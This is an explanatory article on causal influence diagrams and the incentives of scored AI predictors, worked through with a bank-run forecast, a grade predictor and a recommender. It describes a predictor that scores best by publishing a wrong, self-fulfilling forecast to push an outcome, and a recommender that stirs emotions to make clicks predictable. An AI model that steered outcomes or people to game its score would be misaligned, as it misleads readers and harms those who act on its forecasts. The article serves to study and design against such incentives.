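# When a predictor has an incentive to influence what it predicts: analysis with causal influence diagrams

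## Scored predictors and the diagrams used to analyse them

A predictor is a system that answers questions or gives probabilities and is scored on how well its answers match what later happens. Designers choose the score to reward accurate prediction. But when people act on a forecast, it becomes one of the causes of the outcome. The predictor can then score well either by predicting the outcome or by shifting it towards something easier to predict. Researchers use graphs called causal influence diagrams to work out, ideally before anyone builds the system, whether a given set-up rewards shifting the outcome.

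In a bank run, many depositors withdraw their money at once because they fear the bank will fail, which helps to make it fail. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a particular bank. Readers use this forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If they trust the system, a forecast of 90% leads many of them to withdraw, which makes a run likely, while a forecast of 10% calms them and makes a run unlikely. Either forecast then looks good. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) had raised the same worry in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, about a respected question-answering system that scares off a company's investors by predicting its bankruptcy. In both examples, the system needs no goal beyond a high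 score, because the score rewards accuracy even when the prediction caused the outcome.

Researchers already train predictors on scores of this kind. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained a large language model on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether a named candidate would win a presidential runoff. The reward depended only on the probability the model gave and the outcome. The events were over before training began, so the model's answers could not affect them. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, train on events that are still open. At 20:00 each day their agents search the web and forecast events due to resolve the next day. At 20:30 the following evening the software looks up the outcomes, computes the rewards and updates the model. The forecasting agents in *AlphaBet* (2026) earn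 a similar reward, summed over a series of forecast dates. A forecast of an open event could in principle change the outcome if someone able to affect the event reads it.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule takes a report and an outcome and returns a number. Some natural-looking rules reward dishonest reports. Suppose the score is the probability the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred, and an event has a 0.3 chance of happening. Reporting a probability of p for the event then gives an expected score of 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4p, so the predictor does best by reporting 0 instead of 0.3.

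Proper scoring rules remove the incentive to misreport probabilities. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), they originated in meteorology, where they summarised the performance of probabilistic forecasts, and economists adopted them to elicit people's beliefs. Write S(p, q) for the average score of a report p when the outcome follows the probabilities q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so that no report has a higher average score than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower average score. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is strictly proper, and its negative is the loss that developers use to train language models on text.

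The bank-run example uses the quadratic score, which is also strictly proper:

S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − ||p||²

Here pᵢ is the probability that the report gave to the outcome i that occurred, and ||p||² is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the report. With only two outcomes the formula simplifies. Let p now stand for the reported probability of a run alone. The score comes to 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the run happens and 1 − 2p² if it does not. That is one minus twice the Brier score, the squared error that Turtel and colleagues used (with a minus sign) as one of their five rewards, so the two rules always favour the same report. If the true probability of a run is q, the average score is

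S(p, q) = 1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)²

When q is 0.3, an honest report scores 0.58 on average, a report of 0.5 scores 0.50, and a report of 0.9 scores −0.14. The honest report scores highest because the last term lowers the average score whenever p differs from q.

The analysis so far assumes that q stays fixed as p varies, so the middle term, −2q(1 − q), is a penalty for the event's uncertainty that the predictor cannot change. But when the report influences the event, q changes with p. The penalty is largest at q = 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain either way, so a report that makes the outcome more certain can raise the expected score even if it is less accurate. To tell when a predictor has this kind of influence, we need a diagram of what causes what.

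### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The parents of a node X are the nodes with arrows into X, and its descendants are the nodes you can reach from X by following the arrows.

A structural causal model gives each variable a function that computes its value from its parents and its own noise term, which represents all the influences the modeller left out. The noise terms are independent of each other. Once their values are fixed, the functions determine the values of all the variables.

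The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, leaving out the noise. The gas level equals the knob setting, from 0 to 3, if the gas is connected. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter and is zero otherwise. A flame of 1 cooks meat on the grill rare, and a flame of 3 cooks it well done. So if the gas is connected, the knob is at 3 and someone presses the igniter, the meat comes out well done.

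A cook could also set the flame to 1 by some outside means, such as kerosene and a match. This intervention is written do(Flame = 1). To compute its effect, we replace the function for the flame with the constant 1 and leave every other function unchanged. In the graph, the intervention removes all arrows into Flame. The meat comes out rare, while the gas level stays at 3. A cook can infer something about the gas level from seeing a low flame, but not from setting the flame by hand.

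Information can therefore flow through a graph along paths that causation does not follow. The d-separation rule determines, from the graph alone, whether X can still be informative about Y when the variables in a set Z are already known. It is applied to three consecutive nodes on a path at a time.

- In a chain such as Gas level → Flame → Meat cooked, the gas level is informative about the meat. Knowing the flame blocks the path, because the gas level then adds nothing.
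- A fork has a common cause in the middle. A bank's bad loans spoil its accounts and also make a run more likely: Accounts ← Loans → Run. The accounts are informative about the run even if they have no effect on it. Knowing the state of the loans blocks the path.
- A collider has a common effect in the middle, as in Gas level → Flame ← Igniter, and behaves the opposite way. Whether someone pressed the igniter is no guide to the gas level, so the path starts out blocked. But suppose that the flame is off. Anyone who then learns that the igniter was working can conclude that there is no gas. Knowing the common effect, or any descendant of it, opens the path.

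*d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), from Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, notes that statisticians call the collider pattern "explaining away". Once an effect is observed, finding one cause makes the other less likely, and ruling one out makes the other more likely. A path is blocked if any piece of it is blocked, and Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them.

### Adding a decision and a score

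Influence diagrams add decisions to such graphs. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates their invention to the mid-1970s, when they began to replace unwieldy decision trees. They were meant to help people decide, and *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) stresses that a computer can process them and a person without technical training can read them. From 2019 on, Everitt and colleagues used them to model a machine-learning system as the decision-maker, which helps its designers foresee what training will reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the definitions that most later work builds on, and requires every arrow to be causal, which older influence diagrams did not.

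A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent the system's choices, utility nodes represent the quantities it is trained to maximise, and structure nodes (also called chance nodes) represent everything else. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow from a variable into a decision node is called an information link and means that the system has that variable's value when it decides.

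A structural causal influence model has a function and a noise term for every node except the decision. A policy is a possibly random rule for choosing a decision based on observations. Adding a policy turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions work as they did in the grill example. An optimal policy maximises expected total utility. The model's definition covers only variables with finitely many values, so strictly speaking a predictor chooses from a finite list, such as the whole percentages from 0 to 100.

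Researchers still use the notation to study question-answering systems. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) draw a weather reporter with information links to its answer from three measurements and the user's question. Sunshine influences the measurements, but nobody records it, so it has no arrow to the answer or the training score.

### The standard diagram

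For a predictor with readers, six nodes are enough:

C → E → D, C → Y, D → R → Y, D → U, Y → U

| Node | Kind | In the bank-run case |
|---|---|---|
| C, common cause | structure | the true state of the bank's loans |
| E, evidence | structure | the accounts and news that the predictor receives |
| D, report | decision | the published probability of a run |
| R, readers' actions | structure | what depositors do after reading the forecast |
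| Y, scored outcome | structure | whether a run happens |
| U, score | utility | the quadratic score of the report against the outcome |

The bad loans show up in the accounts and also make a run more likely. The predictor sees the accounts and publishes a forecast, the probability of a run. Depositors read it and act, which affects whether there is a run, and the score compares the forecast with the outcome. The only information link is E → D. The missing arrows are also fairly strong assumptions. Without an arrow from C to D, the predictor cannot look at the loans directly, and without one from E to R, depositors learn about the accounts only through the forecast.

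Two paths connect the report D to the outcome Y, leaving aside the path through the score, where the arrows from D and Y collide. The first, D ← E ← C → Y, is a fork in which the state of the world C affects the outcome directly and the report through the evidence E. A predictor that only foresees the outcome relies on this path. In the second, D → R → Y, the report affects the outcome through the readers' response R. Both paths produce a correlation between forecasts and outcomes, so a good track record cannot show which path produced it. An intervention can distinguish them, because under do(D = 0.9) the report no longer depends on the evidence, and any change in the probability of a run must have come through the readers.

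The diagram does not show how much the readers matter, because a function may ignore one of its inputs. In one model with this graph, deposit insurance keeps everyone calm, and the chance of a run is the same whatever the newspaper prints. In another, the forecast determines whether the bank survives. Everitt and colleagues call the graph "compatible" with both models. Their theorems concern which incentives a graph admits, where a graph admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. Similarly, as Everitt and colleagues recall in the 2019 paper, d-separated variables are independent in every model with a given graph, while variables that are not d-separated are dependent in at least one.

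If a graph does not admit the incentive and its arrows are right, the incentive is absent however the numbers are filled in. A graph that admits the incentive shows only that it may be present. Working from the graph alone is usually worth this loss of precision, because the numbers are hard to get. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that learning agents do not have the full model in practice, but that a "coarse, qualitative understanding" of it is enough to draw the graph.

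### The bank run in numbers

To see how large an effect is, one has to pick a model. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the readers' response with a reaction function f, which gives the probability of a run once the newspaper has published the report p:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

In the standard diagram, f(p) is the probability that Y occurs under do(D = p), for one particular value of the evidence E. It averages over everything the predictor cannot see, including the state of the loans.

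A report is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still correct after publication. The product in the formula is zero only at the three self-consistent reports, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The graph has no loop, even though p appears on both sides of the equation, because the report comes before the run and the equation only compares the report with its effect.

The example does not include the case in which nobody reads the forecast, so for comparison, assume that a run then has probability 0.3. A predictor whose forecast nobody reads should report 0.3, which gives it an average score of 0.58, as computed above. If the newspaper prints 0.3, the forecast reassures some depositors and the probability of a run falls to f(0.3) = 0.246, so the forecast is too high.

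It is only slightly wrong, though, as is typical of this function. The true probability ends up a little below the published one between 0.1 and 0.6, and a little above it between 0.6 and 0.9, so a report of 0.7 leads to 0.718. The largest gap is 0.081, at a report of zero. Readers in this model largely make whatever the newspaper prints come true. A system that always reported 0.1 and one that always reported 0.9 would both be exactly right about the chance of a run, but a run would be nine times as likely under the second.

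## Response incentives: what an optimal forecast depends on

A newspaper could feed its bank-run predictor anything from the bank's accounts to the day's weather, but an optimal forecast need not use all of these inputs. The forecast can also depend on things the predictor never observes, such as the state of the bank's loans, because they affect what it does observe. Identifying which information is worth having is therefore a separate task from identifying which changes in the world would change the forecast.

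### Which information is worth having

An observation is material if the system's best attainable score would fall without it. Write V*(M) for the highest expected utility that any policy achieves in the model M. An observation X is material if

V*(M without the link X → D) < V*(M)

Suppose nobody reads the bank-run forecast. Half the time the accounts look sound and the chance of a run is 0.1, and half the time they look shaky and the chance is 0.5. A predictor that can't see the accounts does best to report the average, 0.3, for an expected score of 0.58. A predictor that can see them reports 0.1 or 0.5 accordingly, and its expected score is (0.82 + 0.50)/2 = 0.66, so the accounts are material.

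The gain of 0.08 is their value of information. The concept also covers variables the system does not observe. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines the value of information of a variable X for a decision D as the best expected utility with the link X → D in the model minus the best without it. The definition excludes descendants of D, because a link from an effect of the report back into the report would create a loop.

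Often the graph alone shows that an observation is immaterial. Let Pa^D be the parents of the decision, which are the system's observations, and let U^D be the utility nodes that descend from the decision. An observation X is nonrequisite if

X ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {D} \ {X})

where ⊥ stands for d-separation. In words, X adds no information about any score the decision can affect, for someone who already knows the decision and the system's other observations. If the condition fails, X is requisite.

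The known variables must include the decision D. Otherwise the path X → D → U would always be open, and that path shows only that X can influence the report, not that X improves it. The known variables must also exclude X, because observing X adds no information if X is already known. Everitt and colleagues point out that a criterion Nielsen and Jensen proposed in 1999, taken literally, includes X among the known variables and so misses observations that the system needs.

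In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot measure. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone. The step count is requisite, because physical activity affects both the steps and the user's fitness. The distance estimate is nonrequisite, because it adds no information about activity beyond the step count. Physical activity has value of information, and the system can partly infer it from the steps.

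Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that a graph with a single decision D admits value of information for X exactly when X is requisite after one adds the link X → D. A theorem of this kind shows that a graphical criterion is both sound and complete. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls a criterion sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, that incentive is absent from every model of the graph. The criterion is complete if it rules out the incentive whenever the graph alone is enough to do so.

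Soundness follows from d-separation. Completeness is harder to prove, because a variable can be informative about the score without changing the best decision or the score it achieves. The proof therefore has to construct a model in which observing the variable raises the expected score. Van Merwijk and colleagues illustrate this with the simplest case, in which X is a fair coin toss and the utility is 1 if the decision matches X and 0 otherwise. A system can get a utility of 1 every time if it observes X, but can average only 0.5 if it doesn't.

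Paths with colliders need a more complicated construction. Suppose the decision has to match a hidden sign, +1 or −1, and the utility is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. One observation shows a second, independent sign, and another shows the product of the two signs. Neither observation is useful alone, but their product is the hidden sign. Losing either one reduces the expected utility from 1 to 0.

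These results cover the standard diagram because it has one decision. Van Merwijk and colleagues extended them to diagrams with several decisions, where the system can optimise each decision without knowing which rules the earlier ones followed. Progress on the remaining diagrams is only partial, and *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) adds to it.

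### Building the minimal reduction

The minimal reduction is the graph that remains after one deletes the information links from all nonrequisite observations. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a university that predicts applicants' grades and does not want to treat them differently by race or gender:

Race → High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy

High school → Predicted grade ← Gender

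Predicted grade → Accuracy

The predicted grade is the decision and its accuracy is the utility. The predictor observes each applicant's high school and gender. In this invented cohort, race affects which school an applicant attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and that quality affects their grade. Gender has no effect on the school, education or grade.

To build the reduction, we test each observation in turn.

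- **High school.** We treat gender and the predicted grade as known. Neither lies on the path High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy, so the path is open and high school is requisite.
- **Gender.** We treat high school and the predicted grade as known. The predicted grade blocks the path Gender → Predicted grade → Accuracy. There is also a longer path: Gender → Predicted grade ← High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy. Here the predicted grade is a collider, so knowing it opens that part of the path, but knowing the high school blocks the path further along. Gender is nonrequisite, and we delete its link.

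Links from nonrequisite observations can safely be deleted all at once, because the proof by Everitt and colleagues shows that observations which are nonrequisite one by one are also uninformative together. Suppose two newspapers reprint the same accounts, so that a predictor can do without either one but not both. If the predictor does not see the accounts themselves, both newspapers are requisite, so neither link is deleted. An open path runs from each newspaper through the accounts and the loans to the run, and knowing the other newspaper does not block it.

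### When the decision has to respond

A policy responds to a variable X if, for at least one setting of the noise terms, some intervention do(X = x) would change the decision. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

A response incentive describes how a forecast depends on a variable when the policy stays fixed during an intervention on that variable. Everitt, Fox and colleagues call this a post-policy intervention in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. In Friedl and colleagues' weather reporter example, the station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". A system that keeps its old policy goes on reporting no wind, whereas a capable system that learns of the fault stops relying on the gauge.

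The definition requires every optimal policy to respond to the variable, which excludes accidental dependence. If two predicted grades tie for the best expected score for some applicant, a policy that uses gender to choose between them is still optimal. Another optimal policy chooses between them without using gender, so responding to gender is not needed for the best score.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with one decision D admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path X → … → D. In the grade example, the minimal reduction contains the path Race → High school → Predicted grade, so the graph admits a response incentive on race. The reduction removes the only path from gender to the predicted grade, so the graph does not admit a response incentive on gender.

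The soundness proof goes as follows.

1. Start with any optimal policy. Pick a value for each nonrequisite observation, choosing values that can occur together, and alter the policy so that it always acts as if it had observed them. In the grade example, the altered policy might treat every applicant as a woman.
2. The altered policy is still optimal. Given the decision and the requisite observations, the nonrequisite ones say nothing about the score, so a decision that is best for one of their values is just as good for the others.
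3. The altered policy uses only the information links in the minimal reduction. If that graph has no directed path from X to D, an intervention on X cannot reach the decision.
4. So at least one optimal policy ignores X, whatever functions and noise terms fill in the graph. X has no response incentive in any of these models.

The criterion is also complete, meaning that no test based on the graph alone could rule out more response incentives. Whenever a directed path remains, Everitt and colleagues can build a model in which every optimal policy responds to X. They reuse the hidden-sign construction and make one of the needed signals depend on X, so that setting X to zero erases that signal. Optimal decisions always match the hidden sign before this intervention and match it no more often than chance afterwards, so the intervention must change some of them.

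Whether the incentive is present still depends on the model. If all high schools taught equally well, an optimal predictor could ignore the school, and race would have no response incentive.

### Responding to race without needing to know it

Race has no value of information in this example, even though it admits a response incentive. Observing an applicant's race would not help a predictor that already observes their high school, because the school blocks every useful path from race to accuracy when we add the link Race → Predicted grade. A change in race can still alter the prediction by altering which school the applicant attends.

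The university can remove the response incentive by hiding the high school from the predictor, because race then has no directed path to the prediction. But nothing then blocks the path Race → High school → Education → Grade, so knowing race would now help predict the grade.

| Variable | Predictor observes the high school | Predictor does not |
|---|---|---|
| Race | response incentive, no value of information | value of information, no response incentive |
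| Gender | neither | neither |

*What the graph admits for each variable.*

The redesign is therefore fragile. Suppose the university later adds applicants' postcodes to the inputs, and race affects where people live. The postcode then gives information about race, and through race about the school. This makes the postcode requisite, so the response incentive on race returns through the path Race → Postcode → Predicted grade.

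### Counterfactual fairness

Response incentives correspond to a standard definition of discrimination, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if

Pr(D_{a′} = d | pa, a) = Pr(D = d | pa, a)

for every decision d, every set of observations pa, and all values a and a′ of the attribute. D_{a′} is the decision the policy would have made if the person's attribute had been a′, with all the consequences of that change. For race, this includes the effect on which school the applicant attended.

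Kusner and colleagues showed that a predictor is fair in this sense if it uses only variables that are not descendants of the attribute. Their result does not establish fairness for race or gender in the grade example, because the school is a descendant of race and the predictor receives gender directly. Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. The university can therefore drop gender from the inputs without losing accuracy. Dropping the high school reduces accuracy if schools differ in ways that affect grades.

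Excluding descendants of the sensitive attribute can leave little to predict from. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) notes that in some problems they make up most or all of the available features. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes another approach, which keeps these features but combines the prediction for the actual person with predictions for counterfactual versions of that person, weighting each by the probability of its attribute value. This requires a causal model good enough to infer the counterfactual versions' records.

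A response to a sensitive attribute is not always objectionable. Berkeley once admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied to more competitive departments. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues compare two imaginary universities that both use applicants' choice of department. One uses it to fill each department with the right number of students, and the other covertly uses it as a proxy for gender to skew its intake. Gender affects admission by the same path in both, so a test for response incentives can't distinguish them, but a test for value of information can, because only the second university could gain from knowing an applicant's gender.

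### The test applied to the bank-run forecast

In the standard diagram, the path E ← C → Y → U is open given the report D, because the predictor does not observe the loans C. The evidence E is therefore requisite. It is the only observation, so the minimal reduction is the original diagram. That diagram contains the path C → E → D, so it admits response incentives on both the evidence and the loans.

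In the numerical example at the start of this section, the incentives are actually present, not just possible. The quadratic score is strictly proper, so the only optimal policy reports 0.1 when the accounts look sound and 0.5 when they look shaky. If a fraudulent manager makes shaky accounts look sound, the report falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the loans are as bad as before. A change in the loans affects the report only if it changes how the accounts look.

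The loans (C) also admit value of information. If the predictor could inspect them directly, the accounts (E) would become nonrequisite, because knowing C blocks the only useful path from E to the outcome.

Readers' reactions can remove these incentives without changing the graph. Suppose depositors trust the newspaper so completely that a report of zero always prevents a run, however bad the loans are. A predictor that always reports zero then earns the maximum score of 1 without using the accounts, and its report does not respond to the loans.

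No forecast in this diagram can respond to the run itself. The report already affects the run through the readers, so a directed path from Y back to D would create a cycle, which causal influence diagrams don't allow. The intervention do(Y = run) forces a run whatever the depositors would otherwise have done, but it doesn't change the forecast, which the newspaper has already printed. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a man who checks the weather forecast before deciding whether to water his lawn. His decision responds to the weather, but it can't respond to how green the grass later becomes. Similarly, a bank-run forecast that seems to respond to a future run is responding to the run's earlier causes, such as bad loans that show in the accounts.

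The restriction comes from the outcome's place in the graph. In the weather example of Friedl and colleagues, sunshine is upstream of the answer, so the answer can respond to the outcome it is meant to predict. A forecaster trained on past events, like the language model of Turtel and colleagues, could also respond to the outcome if its evidence accidentally included an article reporting it. The graph would then contain the path Y → E → D, and the system could look up the outcome instead of forecasting it.

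## Instrumental control incentives: influencing a variable in order to score

Response incentives describe how a forecast depends on a variable, such as a bank's loans, which it need not affect. A forecast can also affect people it doesn't depend on, such as the bank's depositors. To analyse this influence, we need to know which variables the predictor can change with its report and whether changing them affects its score. An older concept, value of control, covers only the effect on the score.

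### Value of control

A variable has value of control if the system could score higher by setting that variable's mechanism itself. Formally, X has positive value of control if

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π,g} E_π[U_g]

The left side is the highest expected utility in the unmodified model. On the right, the system chooses both a policy π and a new function g for X. The function g can depend only on X's existing parents and noise term.

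In the earlier example of the unread bank-run forecast, the chance of a run is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and a predictor that sees the accounts scores 0.66 on average. Suppose the chance is 0.1 when the loans are sound and 0.5 when they are not, and the accounts always show which is the case. If the predictor could make the loans sound every time, it would always report 0.1 and score 0.82 on average. If it could decide whether a run happens, it would score 1. The loans and the run therefore both have value of control, although a forecast that nobody reads can't influence either.

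In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph with one decision admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path X → … → U. The criterion uses the minimal reduction because an optimal policy can ignore nonrequisite observations, so changing one cannot raise the best attainable score through its effect on the decision.

The path may run through the decision, in which case controlling the variable is valuable because it improves the system's information. In their 2019 calorie example, Everitt and colleagues distinguish physical activity, which affects fitness directly, from the step tracker's firmware, which affects it by making the step count more accurate and so improving the advice. Dirty gym clothes have value of information because they are a sign of exercise, but they have no value of control because dirtying them some other way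 doesn't improve fitness.

This criterion is too broad for a predictor. In the standard diagram, every node other than the report has a directed path to the score, and that includes the loans and the accounts. Everitt and colleagues found the same problem in a diagram of a system that recommends posts to a social media user and gets utility from clicks, where even the opinions the user held before seeing any posts have value of control.

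The 2019 "intervention incentive" was another name for value of control, so it had the same fault. Everitt and colleagues used it to show that a question-answering system can gain from influencing the world when people read its answers. The incentive remained when nobody read the answers, so they had to add separately that the system could not act on it.

Value of control remains useful as a warning, because a diagram may be wrong about what a system can influence. Everitt and colleagues mention a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code. But value of control does not distinguish a published forecast from an unread one, so in 2021 they introduced a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive, which applies only to variables that the decision can influence.

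### Two copies of the report

To test whether a system benefits from the influence it already has over a variable X, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, X has an instrumental control incentive. Giving the system full control of X cannot show whether it benefits from its existing influence.

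For the bank run, let X be the outcome Y. One copy of the forecast goes to the depositors and the other goes to the scorer. We can then change what the depositors read while still scoring the original forecast.

The formal definition expresses this with a nested counterfactual, a "what if" inside another "what if". There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given the observations pa, if for every optimal policy π*

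E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]

The symbols mean the following.

- **pa** is one particular set of values for the system's observations, such as the accounts of one bank on one day.
- **E_π*[ … | pa]** is the average over the noise terms, given that the system has observed pa and follows the optimal policy π*.
- **U** is the total utility, which for a predictor is its score.
- **d** is a decision the system could have made instead. To show that the incentive exists, it is enough to find one d that satisfies the condition.
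- **X_d** is the value X would have had under do(D = d).
- **U_{X_d}** is the score if X had that value while the system still made the decision its policy prescribes.

In words, the condition is that, given these observations, the average score would differ if X had turned out as it would have after decision d. We compute the left side by fixing the noise terms and evaluating the model twice.

1. Set the decision to d, leave the noise terms alone, and write down the value of X.
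2. Restore the decision that the optimal policy makes. Set X to the value from step 1, recompute everything downstream of X, and read off the score.

The left side is an average over the noise terms compatible with the observations. Statisticians who study mediation call the difference between the two sides a natural indirect effect, the part of the decision's effect on utility that passes through X.

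### The path criterion

Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path

D → … → X → … → U

X can also be the utility node at the end of the path, since a system trivially has an incentive to influence its own score. Unlike the criterion for value of control, this one can be applied to the original graph, because the minimal reduction removes only arrows into D, and a directed path that starts at D cannot include such an arrow without forming a loop.

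For soundness, suppose there is no such path. Then at least one of its two halves is missing.

- If no directed path leads from D to X, the decision cannot affect X. For every setting of the noise terms, X_d equals X, so putting X_d in place of X changes nothing.
- If no directed path leads from X to a utility node, replacing X with any other value leaves the utility as it was.

Either way, the two sides of the condition are equal for every policy, optimal or not, and for every model with that graph.

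To prove completeness, suppose there is such a path. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and fix every other variable at 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had after decision 0, X would be 0, and so would every later variable on the path, including the utility. The utility would therefore be 0 instead of 1, so X has the incentive in this model.

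Any graph that admits an instrumental control incentive on X also admits value of control for X. The same does not hold for individual models, since the model in this proof has an instrumental control incentive on X but no value of control for X. The system already earns the maximum of 1 through its decision, so it would gain nothing from setting X directly.

In the recommender example, the criterion leaves only the clicks and the opinions the user holds after seeing the posts. It excludes the earlier opinions because the posts cannot change them. According to Everitt and colleagues, the incentive to influence the later opinions could matter because, if emotional users click more predictably, the system can raise its click rate by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

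Researchers have also applied the criterion to agents that act many times. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses each action for its effect on all later rewards. *MONA* (2025) analyses an agent that chooses each action only for the immediate reward and an overseer's approval. According to the paper's theorem, when the ordinary agent acts, it has a control incentive on every state and reward from then on, whereas the second agent has one only on the next state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof checks paths in the diagram. This is enough to establish where incentives are absent, but where the theorem claims an incentive is present, it shows only that the graph admits one.

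When there are several decisions, an incentive at one can depend on the others. Carey gives the example of a two-digit lock that opens at 9-9. Someone who has entered 9 first has an incentive to control the second digit, but someone who has entered 8 does not, because the lock will stay shut anyway. The single-decision criterion can still rule out an incentive. If there is no suitable path when we treat the other decisions as ordinary chance nodes, the incentive is absent whatever policies are used for those decisions.

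### The test applied to the bank run

In the standard diagram, the readers' actions and the outcome both lie on the path D → R → Y → U, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on each. The accounts and the loans are not downstream of the report, so there can be no such incentive on either. To check whether the numerical example has the incentive on the outcome, we first need to find the predictor's best report.

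Putting the reaction function's probabilities, which hold for one state of the accounts, into the quadratic score gives these averages:

| Published report | Resulting chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | 0.623 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

*Expected quadratic score of a forecast that depositors read.*

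The highest-scoring report is 1, meaning that a run is certain. This is incorrect, since the chance of a run after that report is published is 0.946. The self-consistent reports 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all score lower.

The two penalties in the quadratic score explain why. Moving from 0.9 to 1 introduces an error of 0.054, which costs the predictor about 0.006. But it also makes the run more certain, which reduces the penalty for uncertainty from 0.18 to about 0.102. (How far such distortions can go in general depends on the score and on the readers, which a later section takes up.)

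Now apply the definition with X = Y and d = 0.1. The only optimal report for these accounts is 1, so the right side is 0.892. For the left side, we go on scoring the report of 1 but let the depositors react as if they had read 0.1. The chance of a run is then 0.1. A report of 1 scores 1 if there is a run and −1 if there is not, so the average is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8

The two sides differ, so the predictor has an instrumental control incentive on the outcome. The same calculation shows that it has one on the readers' actions, because the report affects the outcome only through them.

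Separating the two copies of the report in the other direction gives a similar result:

| Report used for the score | Depositors react to 0.1 | Depositors react to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | −0.53 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.892 |

*Expected score when the scored report and the published report can differ.*

Both reports score well only when the depositors have read the same number that the scorer uses.

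If nobody reads the forecast, the best report is 0.3, with an expected score of 0.58. The chance of a run stays at 0.3 even if we let the depositors react as if they had read some other report d. Both sides of the condition are therefore 0.58 for every d, and there is no instrumental control incentive on the outcome. The same result follows from the graph alone, because it no longer has an arrow from D to R. The predictor would still gain from controlling the run if it could, so value of control would still be positive.

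### Side effects

A forecast can also change things that don't affect its score. Suppose the newspaper's forecast moves the bank's share price, but depositors ignore the price. The diagram then has a new node for the price, with an arrow into it from D and no arrows out. A forecast of certain disaster may make the shares worthless, but the predictor would score just as well if the price stayed the same, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the price.

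Carey introduced impact incentives to cover such effects. The definition uses a baseline policy, a measure of distance and a threshold. A variable has an impact incentive if every optimal policy moves it further than the threshold from its value under the baseline. If the baseline is to report 0.1 whatever the accounts show, and the share price would collapse after a report of 1, then the price has an impact incentive.

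The graph admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if that variable and some utility node are both descendants of the decision. They need not lie on the same path. No policy can affect a variable that the decision cannot reach. If the decision cannot reach any utility node, all policies are equally good, so the baseline is optimal and the system need not depart from it.

Suppose the designers try to discourage side effects by subtracting a penalty from the score whenever the share price moves away from its baseline. The price now affects the score, so it lies on a directed path from the report to a utility node. Carey points out that such a penalty creates an instrumental control incentive where there was none before, because the system can gain by holding the variable near its baseline.

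### Intentions

Unlike an incentive, which is a property of the set-up, an intention is a property of a particular agent. Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intended to cause an outcome, roughly, if some other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to collect the money, because he would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The destruction of the car is a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

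The full definition fixes outcomes only in particular settings of the noise terms, and it uses the smallest sufficient set of outcomes and settings. Side effects and lucky accidents therefore do not count as intended.

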